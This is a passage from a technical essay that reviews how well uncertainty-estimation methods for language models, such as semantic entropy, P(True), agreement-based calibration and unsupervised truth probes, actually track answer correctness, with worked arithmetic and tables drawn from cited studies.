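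Chen and colleagues concede that P(True) works differently from methods that compare several answers. They write that it divides the model's internal space into regions of high and low confidence. Their evidence is a plot of the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, recorded while it judged its own answers. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers in which a model represents the text it has processed so far, and the plot shows the two dimensions along which they varied most. The answers with high P(True) formed a dense cloud, separate from those with low P(True). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model tests whether an answer belongs to a cluster of confident beliefs, and that a high score means the answer is close to the cluster's centre.

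But the model computes P(True) from a hidden state, so states with different scores have to differ. Let h be the last hidden state after normalisation, and let v and w be the fixed lists of numbers that the model uses to score the tokens "True" and "False". Then

ln(P(True) / P(False)) = (v − w) · h.

Answers with a high P(True) therefore lie further along one fixed direction than answers with a low P(True). The same would happen with any score that can be read from these states. If the prompt asked whether the answer was about biology, the states would separate by the probability of "Yes", and nobody would call that clustering. The plot does show that the difference between high and low scores is large enough to appear in the two main dimensions. But a classifier trained on marked answers would also separate the hidden states by its own score, and Chen and colleagues say that such classifiers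 are not clustering. The plot therefore can't show that P(True) is a form of clustering while trained classifiers are not.

Under this formula, P(True) also does not measure closeness to the centre of the cloud. A state unusually far along the "True" direction scores higher than a typical confident answer, even though it is further from the centre.

P(True) is better described as classification than as clustering, because it sorts answers into two categories that the prompt fixes in advance. It is also sometimes supervised. Kuhn and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues describe their own version as supervised because its prompt includes such examples.

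P(True) is still not an outside check. A model that has learned a popular misconception may well judge it to be true, just as it may repeat it ten times. Chen and colleagues' worry about this method is reasonable, but it arises because the model is judging itself, not because of clustering.

### Methods that Chen and colleagues exempt

Chen and colleagues say their claim doesn't cover three kinds of method: ensembles, scores based only on token probabilities, and classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong.

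They set token probabilities aside partly because these perform poorly on free-form answers, which is why the field moved to semantic entropy. The evidence for this poor performance is mixed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks with sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.790 for semantic entropy. But *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.89 on TriviaQA for the plain probability of the answer, across six models. The results probably differ because TriviaQA answers are usually a word or a short phrase, which leaves little room for paraphrase.

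The method that Cao and colleagues propose is hard to classify. Before the model answers any questions, they cluster the tokens in its vocabulary, so that "TV" and "television" end up together. If the model writes "television", which had a probability of 0.5, and "TV" had a probability of 0.4, the method counts 0.9 for that step. It multiplies these sums over the whole answer and subtracts the result from 1. This raised the AUROC on TriviaQA to between 0.88 and 0.90. Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that combine token probabilities with repeated sampling and so fall under their claim. But the method needs only one answer, and it clusters words to compute a probability without measuring whether different answers agree.

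An ensemble consists of several separately trained models, and its uncertainty score is high when they disagree. Chen and colleagues exempt ensembles because these methods compare different models, and add that training several copies of a large model is too expensive for most users. But an ensemble has no more access to the right answer than semantic entropy does, so if all its models learned the same false statement, they will agree on it.

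Only the trained classifiers use outside information by design, and Chen and colleagues recommend them for that reason, but they are not always better at finding errors. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.687, about 0.1 below semantic entropy, and it got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Liang and colleagues' results are more favourable, although most of their classifiers' ability to predict errors came from agreement among the sampled answers. They trained classifiers to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. A classifier that used only the distribution of sampled meanings reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908.

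This table sorts the methods by whether they form groups and whether they use marked answers:

| Method | What the score is computed from | Forms groups? | Uses marked answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | several answers from one model | yes | no |
| Eigenvalue sum | several answers from one model | estimates their number | no |
| Average pairwise distance | several answers from one model | no | no |
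| P(True) | the probability of "True" | no | a few, in some versions |
| Stated confidence | what the model writes about its certainty | no | not if it is only prompted |
| Answer probability | the tokens of one answer | no | no |
| Ensemble disagreement | predictions of several models | no | no |
| Classifier on hidden states | the model's internal numbers | no | yes |

Most methods that don't form groups don't use marked answers either, so a method that isn't clustering may still use no information about which answers are correct. The table covers only how the scores are produced. Tests against verified answers work the same way whether or not a score came from clustering.

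### Do the methods flag the same questions?

If these methods all measured the same uncertainty, they should assign the highest uncertainty to the same questions. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of grade-school science questions. For each method, they listed the 10%, 20% and 30% of questions with the highest uncertainty. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

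They don't give the level of overlap to expect by chance. If two methods each flag a share p of the questions independently, both flag p² of them and at least one flags 2p − p², so the overlap expected by chance, the first share divided by the second, is p/(2 − p).

| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue sum | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
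| Eigenvalue sum and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

All nine values are above chance, so the methods share some signal. In the top 10%, two random lists would share 10% of their questions. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum share 24%, semantic entropy and P(True) share 15%, and the eigenvalue sum and P(True) share 37%. The 15% is weak evidence that semantic entropy and P(True) agree more than chance would predict. With 1,000 questions, for example, each list would contain 100, and chance would produce about 10 shared questions with a standard deviation of almost 3.

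The pattern doesn't fit the clustering claim very well. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum both measure how sampled answers divide by meaning, so they should agree the most. Instead, the eigenvalue sum agrees more with P(True), which doesn't group answers at all, than with semantic entropy. The pattern comes from one model and one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

Two methods can flag mostly different questions and both be right, so the low overlap does not establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that there is no stable notion of uncertainty for the methods to measure. Suppose a model gets 400 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and each of two methods flags 100 of those 400. If the methods pick independently, they will share about 25 questions, for a Jaccard similarity of 25/175, or 0.14, which is close to the 0.134 in the table. Two useless methods could also reach 0.134 if they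 shared a bias, such as flagging long answers. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need an answer key to count how many of the flagged answers are wrong.

### Sensitivity to settings

Chen and colleagues also complain that the scores change with settings the user has to choose. They call this a "hyperparameter sensitivity crisis" and compare it to choosing the number of groups in k-means. They rely on earlier studies for the effects of these settings and do no experiments of their own.

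Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens. As it approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and methods that depend on differences between answers stop working, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A high temperature produces more varied answers but more wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Clustering researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose how much to alter the data in a stability test.

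A change in temperature can change the order of the uncertainty scores, and the AUROC depends only on that order. Suppose two questions have one-token answers. On question A, the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. On question B, it gives one answer 80% and each of twenty others 1%. At a temperature of 1, B looks more uncertain, with an entropy of 1.10 against 0.67 for A. At 0.5, the twenty rare answers lose almost all their probability, and A looks more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.62 against 0.03 for B.

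The number of samples matters because small samples can miss rare answers. If a model gives an answer other than its usual one 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The estimated semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for a model that always gives the same answer. Liang and colleagues cite work showing that the usual ways of computing semantic entropy underestimate it, and they also cite a proposed correction. In practice, a modest number of samples seems to be enough for ranking. Kuhn and colleagues find that fewer than 20 are often enough, and Lin and colleagues got a large improvement in accuracy from only three.

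The test for equivalence can matter even more. The Frankenstein example went from 0.90 to 0.33 when a single judgement about two names changed. Lin and colleagues asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its ten answers included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". Few of the answers contradicted each other, so a similarity measure based on the absence of contradiction gave a low uncertainty. A measure based on whether the answers imply each other gave a high uncertainty, which was more appropriate because most of the answers were poor.

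Chen and colleagues argue that the only legitimate way to adapt a score to the risks of its use is to adjust the threshold at which a filter accepts an answer, which trades missed errors against false alarms. Changing the temperature changes the score itself. They are answering the objection that engineers may legitimately choose settings such as temperature, because they have to adapt a system to its risks and a score should respond to how the model generates text. If researchers report only their best settings, they make a method look better than it will be in use, where the task may require a particular temperature or the best value may be unknown. They want scores to stay reliable over the whole reasonable range of settings, and want researchers to report results across that range.

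The demand for reporting is sensible, but a score should change with temperature, because a model gives more varied answers at a higher temperature and a measure of variety should reflect that. How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones should stay steady. There is some evidence that it does across models, though not across temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

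Tuning on separate data is also less suspect. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on 1,000 random questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. That procedure prevents the overfitting that Chen and colleagues describe, as long as the questions asked in practice resemble the test questions. But choosing settings by how well they predict errors requires marked answers, so a method tuned this way is no longer strictly unsupervised. A hospital without marked answers to its own doctors' questions can't tell whether the temperature that worked best on trivia is also best for medicine.

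## When does agreement among a model's own answers track the truth?

The hospital would need far fewer marked answers if the share of sampled answers that agree already matched how often those answers are right. For some models, the two nearly match. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer, a method called self-consistency, and used its share of the 50 as the confidence score. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%.

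Drawing more samples can't establish whether this score is calibrated. It only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model says Paris.

### Why next-token training can calibrate agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model that they usually train further before release. The first stage minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that minimising this loss also calibrates how often the model's answers express each meaning, so that a meaning's share of the answers matches its probability of being correct, even though the training never groups answers by meaning.

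Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each of a large set of questions, but the text it learns from gives that answer to only 60% of them. The loss would fall if the model multiplied the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3, for a split of 60/40. The average saving would be

0.6 ln(6/7) + 0.4 ln(4/3) = 0.023 nats per question.

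If the text gave the model's most likely answer to 70% of the questions, no such adjustment would help. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule that groups answers, the confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss.

The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which existing theorems support only partly. The model also has to make the adjustment one token at a time. In the example, it should multiply the probability of starting with "Paris" by 6/7 and the probability of starting with "Lyon" by 4/3. If it starts with "The", the chance of ending up at Paris may still be 70%, so it should leave the probability of "The" unchanged and make the correction at a later word. The model therefore has to compute at each point how likely its answer is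 to end up with the most likely meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute these chances, it can make the adjustment with only a small extra calculation.

One condition for expecting calibration is that the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It doesn't have to know which answer is right.

According to the theory, agreement among a model's answers reflects the text it learned from, so agreement tracks the truth only as far as that text does. If 90% of the pages on a topic repeat a myth, a model that repeats it in 90% of its samples matches the pages perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and that models may well be miscalibrated on it.

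### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on four families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. One factual set, SimpleQA, consists of questions selected because they were hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The team asked the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, step-by-step reasoning.

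Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Among these models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated because its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer.

To test the condition about prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to produce the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. They used grade-school maths problems and all three styles of answer, which gave 15 combinations. Calibration errors were small where the add-on succeeded. It did badly on step-by-step reasoning and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration errors were high in those cases. The test covered only one model family and one dataset, but its results could have counted against the condition.

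### Step-by-step reasoning and further training

For three sizes of Qwen3 on a set of mostly competition-level maths problems, calibration error depends heavily on the setting. An error of 0.02 means the confidence is off by about two percentage points on average. The direct columns give one figure for each of the two direct styles.

| Model size | Base, direct | Base, step by step | Instruction-tuned, direct | Instruction-tuned, step by step |
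|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018, 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941, 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947, 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030, 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951, 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if the sampled answers almost always agree and are almost always wrong. This result is extreme enough that a problem with extracting the answers may have contributed.

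Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned this way. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Underconfidence is fairly harmless in a filter, which will send some correct answers to a reviewer unnecessarily. Reasoning made the instruction-tuned models overconfident on the competition problems, which is more dangerous.

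Instruction tuning trains a model further to follow requests. It often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or programs rate highly, and this favours overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. If it gives them in those proportions, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gives the likelier one, it will be right 70% of the time and get more reward, but its samples will agree 100% of the time.

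The type of further training therefore matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations, with the same loss as in the first stage of training, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. So the theory applies best to models that few people use, since nearly all chat assistants have been trained further on preferences or rewards.

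### Errors made with high certainty

Even if a model's agreement rate is perfectly calibrated, the agreed answer will be wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 questions with 95% agreement. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*) looked for confident errors like these on questions that a model can answer correctly.

Simhi and colleagues first asked each question plainly, after three worked examples, and kept the questions that the model consistently answered correctly over six attempts. Then they asked these again with different text in front. One version imitates a child who wants help with a school project. In another, the weaker of two students taking a hard test has to answer. They collected the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and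 the semantic entropy of ten samples. For each measure, they set the cutoff for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

These percentages are shares of the errors, which were rare. With the child's prompt, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral base model made 691 errors in 19,607 answers to trivia questions it could answer, or 3.5%. About a fifth of those errors were above the threshold, so confident errors made up about 0.7% of those answers.

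Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. One of the six published examples asks for the measure of the number of species in an area. The answer key has "biodiversity", but the model answered "species richness", which is the standard term. Other errors are clear, such as when the instruction-tuned Mistral model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, although it had earlier given the right publisher. Simhi and colleagues also used strict rules to remove between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors, so they probably removed many real errors too.

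The confident errors tended to recur across the two prompts. For a Llama base model on trivia, the errors with a high first-token probability under each prompt overlapped by 27% (Jaccard similarity), compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the least certain errors also overlapped by 18%, so much of the recurrence is common to errors in general. The gap between the most and least certain errors was larger in the instruction-tuned models. For Mistral on trivia, the most certain errors overlapped by 36% and the least certain by 14%.

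By design, each of these errors contradicts the same model's answer to the plain question. Sampling answers to several wordings would therefore reveal disagreement that sampling with only one wording would miss. This wouldn't help with questions the model gets wrong under every wording.

### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors into four types, based on whether the model can give the right answer to the plain question and whether it is certain of the wrong one. To test the first distinction, they shifted the model's hidden states in a direction associated with right answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors when the model had previously given the right answer, but only 5% to 7% when it had never done so.

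They also replaced the unusual prompts with more natural ones, including instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, the models got between 4% and 14% of the questions they could answer wrong. One Llama model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful responses. Across models and certainty measures, between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident. The results for two Mistral models show a difference between the measures:

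| Model and questions | Confident errors by first-token probability | Confident errors by semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| Base, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions | 28.7% | 31.2% |

Semantic entropy left fewer confident errors than token probability in the base model, but not in the instruction-tuned one. This fits the finding that further training weakens the link between agreement and accuracy, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

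The rates from both studies don't show what share of all errors are confident, because they leave out most errors. The Mistral base model never gave the right answer to 32% of the trivia questions, while its errors on questions it could answer, confident or not, come to only about 3% of all the questions. The errors on questions a model never gets right include misconceptions it has learned, such as Gemma's wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film.

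Simhi and colleagues also tested how well different filters catch confident errors. Filters based on certainty did well on errors overall but much worse on the confident ones, partly by definition, because the researchers had selected those errors for high certainty. But the filters used different measures of certainty from those used in the selection, so switching to another measure is not enough to solve the problem. Classifiers trained with marked answers on the model's hidden states lost much less accuracy on the confident errors.

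### Is agreement a good enough proxy?

Someone could accept all of this and still think agreement is good enough in practice. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so answers that agree are probably right. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which supports this view. Confident errors on questions a model can answer also seem to be rare, at around 1% or 2% of answers for the Mistral base model.

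Chen and colleagues' point about repeated errors is also a reply, because in a field such as medicine a few errors that a model repeats across its answers may do more harm than many errors where its answers vary. An average over all errors doesn't show how often the repeated ones occur.

Agreement can also track the truth well on one set of questions and badly on another. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. They converted semantic entropy to a confidence score with e^(−entropy), so an even split between two answers gives 50% confidence. On TriviaQA, where the model answered 67% of questions correctly, the calibration error was 0.08 and the AUROC was 0.84. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model answered 19% correctly, with a calibration error of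 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.71.

Agreement is a useful signal and may often be enough for ranking answers to familiar kinds of questions, but it is a poor substitute for checking against verified answers. A user who had seen only the trivia results could not have known that the same score was off by 29 points on HotpotQA.

### Will larger models solve the problem?

Larger models give more right answers, which limits how much harm overconfidence can do. A model that is right on 97% of questions can't be overconfident by more than three percentage points on average. This benefit shrinks if people respond to better models by asking harder questions.

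The evidence here suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors don't become easier to detect. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answer directly. In the overconfident settings, they found little correlation beyond the limit that accuracy itself imposes. They note that earlier studies found better calibration in larger models on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose a letter. Simhi and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly more certain. Farquhar and colleagues' AUROC for semantic entropy barely changed between models of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

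This is reasonable evidence against relying on size alone, but it may not apply to the leading models of 2026. These studies tested open models from 2025 or earlier, most of them much smaller. More capable models may have fewer gaps in their knowledge, or may have learned some misconceptions more firmly. The leading models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from either.

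### Training models to make agreement more informative

Developers can also change how much a model's answers agree through training. In standard reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Yu and colleagues point out that wrong answers get the same reward whether or not they agree with each other, so the model can learn to repeat one wrong answer every time.

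They add a second reward that depends on agreement. The model gives eight answers to each question. For each answer, let p be the share of the other seven that agree with it. The extra reward is p if the answer is right and 1 − p if it is wrong. Suppose four answers are right, three give the same wrong answer and one gives a different wrong answer. If both rewards have equal weight, the totals are:

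| Answer | Share of the others that agree | Agreement reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four right ones | 3/7 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Each of the three identical wrong ones | 2/7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The other wrong one | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The right answers get the highest reward, and the repeated wrong answer gets the lowest. With the agreement reward alone, the wrong answer that appeared only once would get the highest reward. When Yu and colleagues trained a model that way, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

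The combined reward can also be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Yu and colleagues raise the weight of the agreement reward from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. By the end, if all eight answers differ and one is right, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 1.2. This may help explain why accuracy on HotpotQA rose less than with the standard reward. Llama's accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% under the standard reward.

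They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. These are the averages over all four:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Standard reward | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
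| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | Calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The standard reward barely changed calibration, while the agreement reward cut the error by 35% to 57%. The improvement also appeared on the datasets not used in training.

The AUROC figures probably overstate somewhat how well agreement tracks correctness. Yu and colleagues count a question as correct if at least half of its 16 sampled answers are right. When the answers scatter so widely that no single meaning accounts for half of them, the question almost automatically counts as wrong, so the labeling rule itself ties low agreement to a "wrong" label. This affects all three columns, but it may raise AUROC most after training that deliberately scatters wrong answers.

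The gain comes from outside information, since each training step uses HotpotQA's answer key to decide which answers should agree and which should differ. Agreement is a better sign of correctness after training because some of that information has been built into the model. Checking whether the effect carries over to another field, such as medicine, again requires marked answers from that field.

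Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use much less outside information. They leave the model's answers alone and train it to state an uncertainty that matches the spread of its sampled answers. The spread is a number S with no natural scale, so they first convert it into a probability of error:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(−(AS + B))).

They fit A and B to a set of answers that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, has marked against an answer key. The marked answers affect the training targets only through A and B.

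On trivia and similar questions, this training reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B's stated uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.07 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. A version trained directly on whether each answer was right had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.83 but a calibration error of 0.16. On grade-school maths, which neither version had trained on, the first version had a calibration error of 0.03 and the second 0.33, and both had an AUROC of about 0.67.

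If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, Jenane and colleagues' method still trains it to state the lowest uncertainty on the scale.

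## Can reliability be shown without any labelled answers?

If Walter Matthau's first film really had been "The Gangster", as Gemma keeps answering, and the model were exactly the same, it would still give the same answers. Any score computed from those answers would therefore be the same too. A confidence of 95% would be reasonable in that case, but it is badly misleading when Gemma's answer is wrong, as it actually is.

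The argument also applies to a whole batch of answers. Suppose a method uses a model's answers to 1,000 medical questions to estimate that 90% are right. In one situation, 900 are right. In another, the model and its answers are the same but the facts differ, and only 600 are right. The method gives 90% in both situations, so its estimate is wrong in the second. Reading the model's hidden states wouldn't help, because they are also the same in both.

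Let D be everything an evaluator can observe without labelled answers, let A(D, F) be the model's accuracy if the facts are F, and let g(D) be the evaluator's estimate of that accuracy. If F₁ and F₂ both fit what the evaluator knows but give different accuracies, g(D) can equal at most one of A(D, F₁) and A(D, F₂).

The argument is weakest where it requires both sets of facts to fit what the evaluator knows. If Paris were not the capital of France, the training text would be different, and so would the models. A fact about Matthau's early career could much more easily have been different without changing the model. An evaluator who assumes that the training text is mostly right about a topic can therefore rule out many of the problem cases. The theory that next-token training calibrates agreement relies on an assumption of this kind. But the samples cannot support the assumption, because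 they look the same whether or not it is true.

Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that no internal index can determine which settings of an uncertainty method capture the true structure, because there is no ground truth. The argument from two situations doesn't need that premise, since there is a fact about Matthau's first film even though the samples don't contain it.

### Estimating accuracy on unmarked questions

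*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this argument for classifiers. Suppose an evaluator has labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. The evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled data only if assumptions about how the two sources differ determine the probability of each label for each input.

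They illustrate this with two common assumptions that give different error rates for the same data. The same conflict can arise with a language model. In this made-up example, the model gets half of a set of marked trivia questions right. Its samples agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. On a set of unmarked medical questions, its samples agree 36% of the time. The evaluator could assume that agreement is as good a sign of a right answer as before, or that right and wrong answers each produce agreement as often as before:

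| | Agreement is as good a sign as before | Right and wrong answers produce agreement as often as before |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all medical answers that are right | 35% | 10% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 75% | 25% |

Both assumptions fit the data exactly. If a hospital automated the agreed answers, a quarter of them would be wrong under one assumption and three quarters under the other.

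Garg and colleagues still propose a practical method. If a classifier gets 80% of the labelled examples right, they find the threshold that 80% of its confidence scores on those examples exceed. If only 55% of its scores on new data exceed that threshold, they estimate its accuracy there at 55%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of difference between the labelled and new data, and it still needs labelled examples to set the threshold.

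Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a method that seems to need no labelled answers. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples, and counted how often the two disagreed on new images. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on between 0% and 20% of them. In practice, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

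They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the collection of all possible training runs is calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs label an image a cat and 20% label it a dog. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of such images really show cats and the rest show dogs, a random run is wrong with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

Suppose that, for each image in a set, 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "not cat". If only half of the images show cats, a random run is wrong 50% of the time, but two random runs still disagree 32% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to two answers sampled from one language model.

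So the method estimates accuracy without labelled answers only by relying on calibration, which itself takes labelled answers to check. Jiang and colleagues say they don't prove why calibration holds. When they tested pre-trained classifiers on a different style of picture from the one used in training, disagreement often still matched the error rate, but it didn't for three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful.

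### Searching for truth inside the model

A more ambitious idea is to look for a direction in the model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, do this with contrast-consistent search. They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the hidden states for each. They subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the final word itself makes less difference. Then they train a small classifier, called a probe, to give each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the training minimises

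(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. The unlabelled probe also held up well against misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

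The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is true, since probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01. In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires labelled answers. They also outline a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

A larger problem is that many properties other than truth satisfy the same condition. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe that gives probabilities of 1 and 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 for the rest, has zero loss.

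This proves only that such probes exist. The paper acknowledges that training may never find them and that a simple probe may be unable to represent them. Its experiments are therefore more worrying than the proof. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Three methods that use no labelled answers then classified the reviews no better than chance. K-means and another standard method sorted the texts by the added word instead, and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its random starting points. When the added text gave the opinion of a character named Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's, though they may have detected only whether the word "positive" appeared twice. Classifiers trained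 on labelled answers worked well throughout.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic would exclude such features, because other people's beliefs can be consistent too. For example, a model that predicts internet text probably represents what astrologers believe, and those beliefs can satisfy every rule of logic.

### Coherence across many questions

More recent results are better for methods without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Their algorithm starts with about eight random labels and then adds or changes labels one at a time. It usually keeps a change that raises the score

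α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple ones, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem as correct.

On TruthfulQA and grade-school maths, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. The TruthfulQA result suggests that a large model can often distinguish a common misconception from the truth, even if it sometimes repeats the misconception. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed.

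They also built a task their method should fail. The model has to judge which of two poems is better according to someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, but it isn't told about this preference. The method did no better than guessing. If someone else preferred poems about the sea, the method would get the same poems and instructions, so it couldn't satisfy both people.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why coherence can improve accuracy. It treats the pre-trained model as a summary of its training data and measures coherence by the probability the model assigns to a whole set of answers. Its guarantees depend on how well the model approximates the process that produced the data. The paper calls the search for coherent answers unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised, since the model has already learned from a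 huge amount of human text, and this text links coherence to the facts.

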